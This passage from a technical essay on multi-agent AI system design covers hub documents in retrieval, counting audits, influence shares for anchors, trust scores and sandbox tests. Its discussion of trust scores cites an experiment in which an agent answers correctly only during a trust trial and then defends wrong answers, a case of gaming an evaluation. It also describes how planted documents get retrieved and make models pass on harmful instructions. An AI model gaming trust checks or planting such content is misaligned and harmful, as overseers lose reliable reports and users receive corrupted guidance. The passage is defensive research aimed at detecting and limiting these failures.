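Modern embeddings can do much worse. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 real queries against 100,000 web passages and retrieved 10 passages for each query. That gave only 69,800 places in the results, so at least 30% of the passages had to be left out. With one poor method of building the vectors, 97% were never retrieved, and about 2,550 passages took up all the places. According to *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026), documents on unpopular subjects are especially likely to be left out because documents on popular subjects crowd them out of the results. A rule about a rare but serious situation could easily be left out for this reason.

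### Auditing a collection by counting

To audit a collection, an auditor can sample queries from the logs, run them through the search the agents use, and count how often each document comes up. The auditor can then check the skewness of those counts and read the documents retrieved most often. The sample should contain the queries the agents sent, which may be worded differently from the users' questions.

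Suppose the support team's workers search seven help documents and read the top two results. These are ten invented queries from their logs:

| Query | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a customer's old orders | General guide | Closing accounts |
| Remove duplicate records | General guide | Test files |
| Restore yesterday's file | Backups | General guide |
| Refund a double payment | Refunds | General guide |
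| Close a customer's account | Closing accounts | General guide |
| Reset a password | Passwords | General guide |
| Clear the test folder | Test files | General guide |
| Refund a late return | Refunds | General guide |
| Renew an expired login link | Passwords | Closing accounts |
| Find a missing backup | Backups | Test files |

The seventh document, the deletion policy, never appears. The counts are:

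| Document | Among the top two (N₂) | First (N₁) |
|---|---|---|
| General guide | 8 | 2 |
| Closing accounts | 3 | 1 |
| Test files | 3 | 1 |
| Refunds | 2 | 2 |
| Passwords | 2 | 2 |
| Backups | 2 | 2 |
| Deletion policy | 0 | 0 |

The average for N₂ is 20/7, or about 2.9, and the skewness is 1.3. If the general guide still describes deleting first and asking afterwards, it's a rival anchor in eight tasks out of ten, while the policy that requires asking first has no influence. The simplest remedy is to add that requirement to the general guide, which the workers already read, and then count again, because the edit changes the guide's vector.

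The N₁ column shows no hub. The guide ranks first no more often than three other documents, and the skewness of N₁ is −0.9. An auditor who looks only at first results would miss the hub, so the count has to use the same k that the agents use.

In a larger audit, *MINER* (2026) ran 8,231 queries against 3,248 images with k = 10. If the results were spread evenly, each image would appear about 25 times, but the most retrieved image appeared 212 times. Adjusting the similarity scores to reduce hubness cut the share of images that no query returned from 1.6% to 0.4%, but the top image still appeared 182 times. An adjustment like this helps neglected items more than it weakens the biggest hub, so someone still has to read the most retrieved documents.

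Near-identical copies can hide a hub, so an auditor should group them before counting appearances. Ten copies of an article that appear 20 times each look ordinary, but together they may reach as many tasks as one document that appears 200 times. A document can also dominate one subject without standing out overall, so *T-Retrievability* (2025) measures concentration separately for each group of similar queries. These counts need a large sample, because a document that turns up for 1% of queries will appear only about ten times in 1,000, give or take three.

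### Natural and planted hubs

The hubs discussed so far arose by accident, but an attacker can also plant one. In research on image search, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, added one such image to a collection of 5,000. It came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 text queries, while the most common natural hub came first for 102. If first places had been spread evenly, each image would have had five.

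Planted text has been much less effective, at least against newer search models. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) added ten planted texts to each of three collections with millions of documents, then tested queries that had not been used to prepare the texts. With Contriever, an older embedding model, at least one planted text reached the top 20 for 49% to 94% of queries, depending on the collection. With seven newer models, the range was 0% to 23%. Texts prepared for one model almost never worked on another. Even with 50 planted texts, fewer than 1% of queries returned one. The study did not test attackers who first build a close imitation of the target model, so keeping the model's identity secret may protect less than these results suggest.

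### Scanning a collection and screening new documents

Counting can also find planted hubs. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores each item by how often and how high it ranks, and by how many unrelated subjects it turns up for. Cisco publishes the tool and employs four of the paper's five authors. In two collections of about 5,000 images, each with ten planted hubs, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs. The top 20 included all ten, along with ten false alarms. In a collection of 5,005 financial texts, the five highest-scoring items were exactly the five planted ones. Those five seem to have been vectors with no readable text behind them, though, so the result may overstate how well the tool works.

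The team also scanned a million ordinary web passages to see how many false alarms to expect. An auditor who reads the top 0.1% would have to read 1,000 passages. All of them scored below 10, while the planted hubs in the other tests scored 13 to 17. A cut-off at 10 would separate these two sets of scores, but it still needs a test in the collection where it will be used, because nobody planted hubs among the million passages.

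The tool works less well when there are many planted items. In a collection of code, its basic count always ranked a planted item above an ordinary one when planted items made up at most 2% of the collection, but did so only 76% of the time when they made up 10%.

A scan finds a hub only some time after it arrives. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, avoid this delay by testing each new document before the search can return it. They run a fixed set of 5,571 test queries and count how many would return the document in the top ten. The average document in their collection of 100,000 reaches the top ten for 0.6 queries, and their system holds a document for review if it does so for more than about four.

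| Type of document | Share held for review |
|---|---|
| Random documents from the collection | 1.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1.1% |
| Natural hubs (the most retrieved 1%) | 86% |
| Planted hubs, as bare vectors | 100% |
| Planted hubs, as actual text | 91% |

The figure for actual text is an average over five runs, with results from 79% to 100%. The figure for bare vectors falls slightly for weaker hubs. It also depends on the embedding model. With one of the five models Pathak and Sharma tried, the screen caught only 58% of the planted hubs aimed at a single subject. Screening added about 3% to the time needed to add a document.

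The 86% is mostly useful, though it looks like a serious flaw. In a clean collection of 100,000 documents, the screen would hold roughly 1,200, and about 860 of those would be natural hubs, which an auditor ought to read anyway. The count doesn't show whether a hub is harmful, so somebody has to judge its content and origin. A designer can also run an intended anchor through the screen. If it raises no alarm, few agents will find it. This is worth checking because writing about a general subject does not make a document a hub. The screen held overviews no more often than random documents.

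The two teams disagree about whether to count separately by subject. Habler and colleagues put ten planted hubs, each aimed at one subject, into a collection with 15 harmless hubs. The harmless hubs took all ten places on the reading list, and the scan found the planted ones only when it used queries on their subject. Pathak and Sharma found that counting by subject added nothing. The difference probably comes from the reading list's fixed length, because harmless hubs can't crowd out planted ones in a screen that holds everything above a threshold. An auditor with time to read a fixed number of documents should therefore scan by subject as well. Pathak and Sharma also found an exception in a collection of Covid research with only 50 queries, where a planted hub could escape both kinds of count.

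### When the search also matches keywords

Many systems use hybrid search, which combines vector similarity with keyword matching, and these detection rates may not carry over to it. The Cisco tool can scan a hybrid search, but its published tests don't measure how well it does so, and Pathak and Sharma studied only vector search.

Hybrid search makes some planted documents harder to retrieve. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of documents in a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security. Vector search returned both documents for 19 of 50 target questions, while hybrid search returned both for none. But between 20% and 44% of pairs prepared with hybrid search in mind got through.

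It gave no protection in a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles. Both kinds of search returned all 25 planted pairs, and the planted documents also came up for 92% to 100% of harmless test questions. Thornton attributes this to security terms standing out among general articles. A document that fills a gap in a collection can therefore become a hub for that subject, whichever kind of search the agents use. A designer who wants a rule to be found should look for such gaps, and an auditor should check which documents already fill them.

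Counting retrievals can also miss a document aimed at one query, whichever search method is used. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a team from Google and the security company Fortinet, planted documents that each matched one known query. With one planted document per query, hybrid search ranked it in the top ten for 89% of queries in one collection and 100% in another. Such a document might have a count of 1, so an audit for hubs would miss it, even though it may reach a few agents on an important question.

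### Being retrieved and being believed

Nₖ measures a document's exposure, not its influence. When Sung and colleagues tested queries with five planted documents each, the top ten still contained at least one relevant document for about 55% of the queries. In those cases, the agent would have had both good and bad material.

Models differ widely in how they respond to misleading text. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), a model answered 92.8% of questions correctly on its own and 36.0% when given misleading text. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a model that knew the right answer gave a wrong one for only 20% of wrong texts. The tests used different questions and texts, so a designer can't use either figure as a general weight for a retrieved document.

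One document can outweigh several. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) put one plausible false source at the top of the search results, and the accuracy of frontier agents dropped sharply even though they could also reach correct sources. The experiment tested only the top position, so a false source further down may have less effect. Thornton gave models two planted documents along with five harmless ones. GPT-5.3 passed on the planted documents' harmful instructions in 7 of 15 scenarios, and Llama 4 did so in 14. The harmless documents may not have contradicted the planted ones, which would make the attack easier than in a direct conflict.

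Evidence from messages between agents suggests the opposite. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) placed a model among seven peers and varied how many of them opposed a wrong answer. Models with at most 4 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 27.8% of the time when no peer opposed it, 15.2% with three opponents and 3.5% with four, so they seem to follow the majority. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted it 7.1% of the time with no opponents, and less often with each opponent added. If models weighed documents in this way, they would rarely adopt a claim from one bad document among several good ones. Search results may differ because they are ordered, and an agent might act on the first one without reading the rest.

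Some models don't give more weight to reliable documents, though it would help if they did. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models two conflicting sources with different track records, then swapped the records. GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source in 99.5% of cases, but the swap had no effect on its choices. Labelling a document as official policy could therefore decide one model's answer without affecting another's. In two other Qwen models, adding an explicit principle for weighing the sources raised the effect of track records by 39 and 47 percentage points.

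Asking a model to check a document first may not stop it from adopting a wrong answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports that models adopted supplied answers in 93% to 100% of tests with logical constraints, even after verifying that those answers were invalid.

A designer dealing with a bad hub would probably do better to put the right rule into several documents that agents already use for different tasks than to repeat it in copies of one document. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), adding different kinds of documents improved answers more than adding copies or paraphrases. The study measured correct answers rather than resistance to a bad document, so it supports this approach only indirectly. The designer can then run the same tasks with and without the bad document to see how much influence it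 still has.

### Instructions that no query chooses

A system may load standing instructions, or a whole handbook, at the start of every task, without any search. Such a text is the extreme case of a hub document because agents receive it on every task, regardless of their queries.

When a rule must always apply, loading it into every task solves the problem of the unread deletion policy. If the system loads the handbook into every task and each worker again gives it a weight of 0.25, the support team's average view is 0.61. If the workers have to search for the handbook and it turns up in 40% of their tasks, its average weight falls to 0.10 and the team's average view falls to 0.53.

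Loading a text doesn't guarantee it a weight of 0.25. A long handbook shares the agent's attention with the rest of the input, and each rule in it shares that attention with the other rules. The designer should measure a standing instruction's effect the same way as a retrieved document's.

The scan and the screen score only documents that a search can return, so they usually miss standing instructions. To find these, an auditor can save the complete input of one agent in each role, mark every passage that appears regardless of the task, and compare each one with the version the designer approved. This check should come before any counting, because no other texts have more readers.

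## Setting an anchor's weight and limiting the cost of capture

A standing instruction that every agent reads can keep a whole group following a rule, but one bad edit to it can turn the group against that rule. Every anchor carries this risk, because its influence share multiplies whatever view it holds, good or bad. The designer can only decide how large that share should be and how hard the anchor is to capture.

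### The best share for a single anchor

Measure views as distances from the right one, so that the right view is 0. Without an anchor, the group's average drifts to D, a random amount with mean zero and variance σ². An anchor with influence share r normally holds 0, but there is a probability q that capture makes it hold H instead. The group's average is then (1 − r)D + rA, where A is the anchor's view, and the expected squared error is

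error = (1 − r)²σ² + q r²H²

The first term is the drift that the anchor fails to remove, and the second is the damage from capture. A larger share shrinks one and increases the other. The error is smallest where its slope, −2(1 − r)σ² + 2rqH², is zero, which gives

best r = σ² / (σ² + qH²)

Suppose σ = 1, H = 5 and q = 0.04, so a captured anchor aims five times as far from the right view as the group typically drifts, and capture happens one time in 25. Then qH² = 1, so the best share is 0.5 and the expected squared error is 0.5. The error is 1 without an anchor and also 1 with a share of 1, because then the group never drifts but follows the anchor all the way to 5 one time in 25.

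The average combines very unequal outcomes. At a share of 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.25 while the anchor is sound and 6.5 once it is captured.

Under the formula, an anchor does more harm than good when r is more than twice the best share, because the error then exceeds σ², its level without an anchor. If q were 0.10, the best share would be 0.29, and any share above 0.57 would be worse than no anchor. The stubborn hub of the six-agent star had a share of 0.67 at a susceptibility of 0.6, so a designer could easily exceed this limit by making an orchestrator an anchor.

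*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) measured something similar for a hub that was not an anchor. Agents built on Qwen2.5-7B kept track of a small record through 12 updates. In a chain, one agent made each update alone, and the accumulated error averaged 2,094. In a star, four agents proposed each update and a judge combined their proposals, which cut the error to 1,184. But changing an input number by 15 moved the star's final number by 444, compared with 238 for the chain. In a third design, four agents criticised each other's proposals and then voted. Its error was 1,241 and its final number moved by only 247, so it got most of the star's benefit without depending on one centre. The experiment covered one small model and one task.

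### What the calculation assumes

The best share depends on several assumptions, and some of them matter a lot.

- Squared error counts a displacement of 5 as 25 times as bad as a displacement of 1. That suits irreversible actions such as deleting data. If harm grew only in proportion to the displacement, and drift followed a normal distribution, the best share in the example would be 1.
- The group's drift averages zero and has nothing to do with capture. A group that leans steadily one way needs a stronger anchor, unless a captured anchor would push it further in the same direction.
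- A sound anchor holds exactly the right view. If the designer's own view is wrong by e, that adds (1 − q)r²e² to the error.
- The chance of capture doesn't depend on the share. An attacker would probably prefer an influential anchor. If q were 0.08r, which is again 0.04 at a share of 0.5, the best share would fall to 0.43.
- The anchor's share stays the same after capture, although a captured agent might argue more forcefully than a sound one.

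The best share depends on H and σ only through their ratio, so their units don't matter. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a typical drift of 0.15 and a displacement of 0.75 give the same best share as a drift of 1 and a displacement of 5.

The hardest number to estimate is q. It may help to think of it as the fraction of time the anchor spends captured, which depends on how often capture happens and how long it goes unnoticed. Faster detection lets a designer use a stronger anchor. Finding captures in half the time, for example, would lower q from 0.04 to 0.02, raise the best share to 0.67 and reduce the error to 0.33.

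### Several anchors that fail separately

Suppose the designer splits the share equally among five anchors. If capture strikes each one independently, the fraction captured has a mean of q and a variance of q(1 − q)/5. The term qH² in the formula then becomes

H² [q(1 − q)/5 + q²]

With the same numbers as before, this is 25 × (0.00768 + 0.0016) = 0.232. The best total share rises to 0.81, and the error falls from 0.5 to 0.19.

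How much using five anchors reduces the variance of the captured fraction depends on how independent their captures are. Let ρ be the correlation between the captures of any two anchors, with 0 for independent captures and 1 for anchors that are always captured together. The variance is then q(1 − q)[1/5 + (4/5)ρ].

| Anchors | Correlation ρ | Best total share | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
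| One | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Five | 0 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Five | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| A very large number | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Five | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Five anchors that always fail together are no better than one. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of anchors can't match five independent ones.

Copies of one model provide little independence. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested three observers built on the same model, which had to infer hidden facts about a teammate from its behaviour. A single GPT-5.4-mini observer was wrong 32% of the time, and all three were wrong together 16% of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 11% and 9%. If the errors had been independent, all three observers would have been wrong together only 3.4% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.15% for Claude Opus 5.5. Three copies of the weaker model were therefore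 equivalent to about 1.6 independent observers, and three copies of the stronger one to about 1.1. The stronger model made fewer mistakes, but its copies shared most of them.

Copies of the same model can still help against random errors. In the experiment by Parks and Alharthi, the chain's accumulated error was 1.8 times the star's, and averaging four fully independent errors would have given a factor of 2. The random errors must therefore have been largely independent, even though all the agents ran on the same model. Copies help less against capture, because whatever misleads one copy will usually mislead the others.

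Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture, or were more accurate. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) compared how GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama settled prediction markets. Llama was wrong in 77% of the cases where DeepSeek was wrong, and the correlations between the models' errors were 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69. If captures were equally correlated, three anchors built on these models would have an expected squared error of 0.43, compared with 0.26 for three independent anchors and 0.50 for one. Captures may be more or less correlated than honest mistakes, and nobody seems to have measured how correlated captures are.

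The effect of correlation is easy to underestimate. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate of agents that vote: (1 − ρ) times the rate for independent agents, plus ρ times the rate for a single agent. By this formula, 11 agents that are each wrong 5% of the time have an error rate of about 4.95% when the correlation is 0.99. The paper nonetheless concludes that they can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still fail only 3.4 times in a million, which would require a correlation below 0.0001.

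Anchors also fail together for reasons unrelated to models. Five documents that one account can edit are effectively one anchor, and so are five agents that learn the rule from the same page. A designer should look for any single event that could change several anchors at once, and count how many anchors it would leave unchanged.

Extra anchors have drawbacks even when they are independent. Someone has to maintain and protect each one, and the chance that at least one of five is captured is 18%, compared with 4% for a single anchor. That risk is acceptable when agents average the anchors' views, because one captured anchor has only a fifth of the total share. It is too high if any one anchor can authorise an irreversible action. Beaumaster and Schrater illustrate the difference with two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. Independence lowers the failure rate from 20% to 4% if the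 task fails only when both beliefs are wrong, but raises it to 36% if the task fails when either is wrong. The designer should therefore require several anchors to agree before an agent deletes anything.

### Capping the weight

If an anchor's position gives it more than the best share, the designer can limit the weight that agents give it. Liu and colleagues do this with exposure pricing. In most systems, nothing limits the total weight that one source receives from its readers. Exposure pricing gives every source a price that starts at 1. After each round, the system multiplies the price by the total weight the source received. Readers then divide each source's score by its price and rescale the results to add up to 1.

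Suppose six agents all read each other. Five of them give the sixth, the hub, a weight of 0.8 and split the remaining 0.2 equally among the other four. The hub gives each of the five 0.2. The hub therefore receives a total weight of 4, and each other agent receives 0.4. After one update, the hub's weight with each reader drops to 0.29, and it soon settles at 0.20, the same as everyone else's.

In their test with 24 agents and a stubborn hub that was always wrong, this rule raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 61% over the discussion. In a game with fewer rounds, in which villagers had to identify a hidden opponent, accuracy rose only from 5% to 18%. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the game's shorter length, since the prices need time to adjust.

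A stubborn agent's influence can far exceed a cap on its weight. Suppose all agents read each other, one is stubborn, and each of the others gives it a weight of 0.2. By the complete-network formula, the stubborn agent's view makes up 23% of each other agent's settled view at a susceptibility of 0.6, 64% at 0.9, and all of it at 1. These shares exceed 20% because the other agents also repeat the stubborn agent's view to each other. When ordinary agents are fully open, a cap only delays their adoption of the lone stubborn agent's view. A cap limits the final influence only if something else also stays fixed, such as the agents' attachment to their own starting views or a second, independent anchor.

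A cap on weight has no effect in a pure star until the designer gives the workers a second source. If each worker also read an independent copy of the rule and split the 0.6 weight it now gives the hub equally between the two, a captured hub's weight would fall to 0.3.

A cap also weakens a sound anchor. The experiments by Liu and colleagues couldn't show this drawback because their hub was always wrong. Their proof that equal influence is best assumes that all agents start with equally reliable information, but a designer adds an anchor because they don't believe that. So it would be better to set the cap near the anchor's best share than to give every source equal influence.

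### Discarding extreme views

Agents can also ignore the views furthest from their own. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, study a rule of this kind, which engineers call W-MSR. Let F be the number of captured sources that each agent should be able to withstand. In every round, an agent does the following:

1. It sorts the views it has read.
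2. Among the views above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Among the views below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It averages the remaining views with its own.

For example, an agent at 0.6 with F = 1 might read views of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0. It discards 0.8 and 0, averages the others with its own view and stays at 0.6. A plain average of all five views would have moved it to 0.52.

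As long as no agent reads more than F captured sources, this rule keeps every ordinary agent within the range of the ordinary agents' starting views, whatever the network looks like. Whether they come to agree does depend on the network. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that, with at most F captured agents in the whole network, the ordinary agents are certain to agree if and only if the network is robust. A network is robust if, for any two groups of agents with no members in common, the members with at least F + 1 sources outside their own group either include everyone in one of the groups or number at least F + 1 across both.

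An agent with only F sources outside its group can discard all of them, so two groups of such agents can hold different views forever. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four, where each agent reads everyone in its own group and two agents in the other. With F = 2, the rule meant to stop an attacker makes each agent discard both outside views, so the two groups never move towards each other, even though no agent is captured.

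This is also why the rule can't protect a star whose hub is captured. Take two workers as the two groups. Each has a single outside source, the hub, so the star fails the condition for any F of 1 or more. With F = 1, each worker discards the hub's view whenever it differs from its own, so neither a captured hub nor a sound one can move the workers. With F = 0, they accept everything. No setting lets a worker keep the hub's good guidance and reject its bad guidance. The rule does help the hub, which can discard the view of one bad worker out of five.

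In other networks, a sound anchor can be discarded just as a captured one would be. If the anchor holds 1 and every other agent holds less, the anchor's view is the most extreme, so agents with F = 1 will discard it. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) gives conditions under which a network using this rule will still follow a chosen value.

When every agent reads the anchors directly, the designer needs 2F + 1 anchors to withstand the capture of F. With F = 1, suppose three anchors should hold 1, but one has been captured and now holds 0. The ordinary agent with the lowest view discards the captured anchor and one sound anchor but keeps the other sound one, so its view rises. The lowest view keeps rising in this way until all the ordinary agents are at 1. If two anchors are captured and hold 0, the highest view falls in the same way until all the ordinary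 agents are at 0.

The three anchors therefore act like a majority vote. With q = 0.04 and independent captures, at least two of the three are captured 0.47% of the time, so the expected squared error is 0.0047 × 25, or about 0.12, compared with 0.19 for five anchors whose views agents average. If the three anchors are always captured together, the expected squared error is 1 again, because this group gives its anchors the full share.

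A captured anchor can also avoid the filter by being less extreme. In a simulation with 14 agents, LeBlanc and colleagues made the best-connected agent malicious. Under plain averaging, it pulled the others outside the range of their starting views, which ran from 0 to 1. With the filter, it couldn't do that, but it could still have led them to any value inside the range by holding that value throughout. When agents start out divided on a rule, that range may include views the designer would consider disastrous.

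*Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) also points out practical obstacles: the designer has to estimate the number of malicious agents in advance, sparse networks may not be robust enough, and checking large networks takes too much computing. A direct check has to go through every pair of groups, about 2.4 million pairs for 14 agents and 100 trillion for 30. In that paper's tests, Friedkin–Johnsen agents did better than the filter on sparse networks.

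A designer can avoid the check by building the network step by step. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that a robust network stays robust if each new agent reads at least 2F + 1 of the existing ones. Five agents that all read each other make a good core because they can withstand two captured agents. Each agent added later must read at least five existing agents to keep that protection.

When the agents are language models, a scoring model also has to turn each message into a number before the agent reads it, because an agent can't reliably discard a persuasive message it has already read. The filter therefore belongs in the software that delivers messages, and the scoring model needs protection too.

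### Adding agents or making them harder to move

The star formulas showed that adding agents dilutes a captured leaf's influence but barely affects a captured hub's. Groups with a dominant wrong source also did badly at every size from 6 to 16 agents in the hidden-opponent game that Liu and colleagues used.

Adding agents can still reduce the need for an anchor. If their drifts are independent, four times as many agents cut σ² to a quarter. In the running example, that lowers the best share from 0.5 to 0.2 and the error from 0.5 to 0.2. But agents built on the same model probably drift in the same direction, in which case adding more raises the cost with little benefit.

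In a star, making the workers harder to persuade helps more. Abedini and colleagues varied the workers' prompts while a stubborn hub defended a wrong answer. Averaged over six models and two sets of questions, 80% of the initially correct answers turned wrong when the workers were very agreeable and made little effort to persuade others. The figure fell to 58% when the workers were moderately agreeable, and to 43% when they were also told to argue for their own answers with moderate force. Having to defend an answer probably makes an agent more likely to keep it. The workers' arguments can't have lowered the figure by persuading the hub, because the hub never changed its view.

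The effect depends heavily on the model. On the everyday reasoning questions, this prompt change cut the rate from 99% to 15% for GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 91% to 89% for Ministral-3-14B. Workers that resist a captured orchestrator will also resist correction from a sound one. A designer could limit this drawback by making workers firm only about the few rules that must never change.

### Trust scores

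Trust scores are meant to avoid that drawback by lowering the weight of unreliable agents only. Abedini and colleagues tested them in groups of six agents, one of them stubborn. The system owner gave the agents questions with known answers and scored each agent on its first answer, before it had read any messages. In one version, an agent's score was the square of its accuracy over ten trial questions, so 80% correct gave 0.64, and the score stayed fixed afterward. The system attached the scores to the agents' messages and told the recipients to follow the most trusted agents, even against a majority.

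This worked well against an agent that was wrong from the start, but it backfired when the agent answered correctly during the trial and defended wrong answers afterwards. The table shows the fraction of initially correct answers that turned wrong.

| Model | No trust scores | Frozen scores, agent wrong throughout | Frozen scores, agent right only during the trial | Trial plus random checks, agent right only during the trial |
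|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

With frozen scores, every model did far worse than with no trust scores. GPT-OSS-120B went from being the hardest model to mislead to the easiest, perhaps because it most faithfully followed the instruction to defer to trusted agents.

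The last column shows results when the owner kept checking a random 20% of the questions after the trial and updated the scores. This recovered more than all of the loss for Ministral and Qwen, and between 75% and 93% of it for three other models, which still did worse than they had without trust scores. So scores with continued checks are not clearly better than no scores against an agent that can recognise the trial.

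The update rule explains part of the remaining damage. It smooths out single mistakes, so an agent that leaves the trial with a perfect score of 1 still has 0.92 after one failed check, 0.78 after two and 0.61 after three. Its score drops below 0.5 only at the fourth failure, which takes about 20 questions on average when one question in five is checked. A faster rule would catch such an agent sooner but would also lower scores more for honest mistakes.

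Abedini and colleagues averaged these results over all three positions, so the averages don't show how well trust scores work against a captured hub. In the equations, trust weights don't affect the workers in a star. In practice, a worker that sees a low score might trust its own answer more, which would amount to a lower susceptibility.

An anchor that fails only on rare, important questions is even harder to catch. Suppose a captured anchor is wrong on one task in 100, and the owner checks one task in five at random. The first failed check comes after 500 tasks on average, by which time the anchor has given the wrong view five times. Its overall accuracy is 99%, so its trust score will soon recover. If an anchor guards a particular rule, the owner should focus checks on cases where that rule applies, and a single clear failure should lead to a review instead of a slightly lower score.

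### Replacing each hub in a sandbox

All these limits depend on knowing each hub's influence, which the equations only estimate. The auditor can measure it by copying the system into a sandbox without real data or outside connections, replacing one hub at a time with a source that holds a harmless wrong view, and recording how far the other agents' views move.

The table shows the Friedkin–Johnsen predictions for the support team and its rule about deleting data. The last column gives the shift divided by the change in the replaced node's own view.

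| Node replaced | View before | Test view | Shift in the other agents' average | Shift per unit of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 0.69 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.48 |
| Memory store | 0 | 1 | +0.37 | 0.37 |
| Handbook | 1 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| One worker | 0.43 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.09 |

The store already holds the wrong view, 0, so its test view needs to be 1. Replacing it with another source at 0 would show no shift and make the most influential text in the team look harmless. The orchestrator has the largest effect per unit of change. Its final answer to the user would be wrong whatever the workers believed, so the auditor should record the output as well as the agents' views.

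The test view has to be harmless but similar to the real rule. Agents that readily accept a new date format may be much more stubborn about deleting data, or the reverse. The *ValueFlow* measurements showed how much influence can vary between questions. For the support team, a suitable test view might be that agents can delete a certain kind of dummy file without asking.

As in Dhayalkar's tests of pairs of agents, the auditor also needs control runs in which nothing changes. If the team's average varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between 20 runs with the replacement and 20 without it has a standard error of about 0.03. That is enough to detect the handbook's effect, but detecting a single worker's effect of 0.04 would take at least 50 runs of each kind. Each run should last as many rounds as a real task, because influence can take many rounds to build up.

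Anchors that could fail together should also be replaced together in tests. If three of them run on one model or take their text from one page, testing them separately will show three small effects and miss their large combined effect. It also helps to move the test view away from the right one in small steps, because agents that ignore a sudden change may follow a gradual one.

There is some evidence that planting errors is a better test than measuring accuracy. Beaumaster and Schrater compared two ways of deciding whether a team should act on a model's guesses about its teammates. One allowed the team to use the model if it was accurate enough. The other replayed tasks with planted errors to measure how much harm mistakes did, and combined this with data on how often the model's errors occurred together. For one type of model not used in developing the method, the accuracy rule allowed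 harmful use in 17 of 20 trials, and the planted-error method allowed it in one.

After each test, the auditor should restore the original hub and keep the team running. If the other agents return to their earlier views within a few rounds, a real capture would do most of its damage before someone noticed it. If they don't, the wrong view has probably reached a memory store or another agent's notes, and the auditor can use the sandbox copy to find out where.
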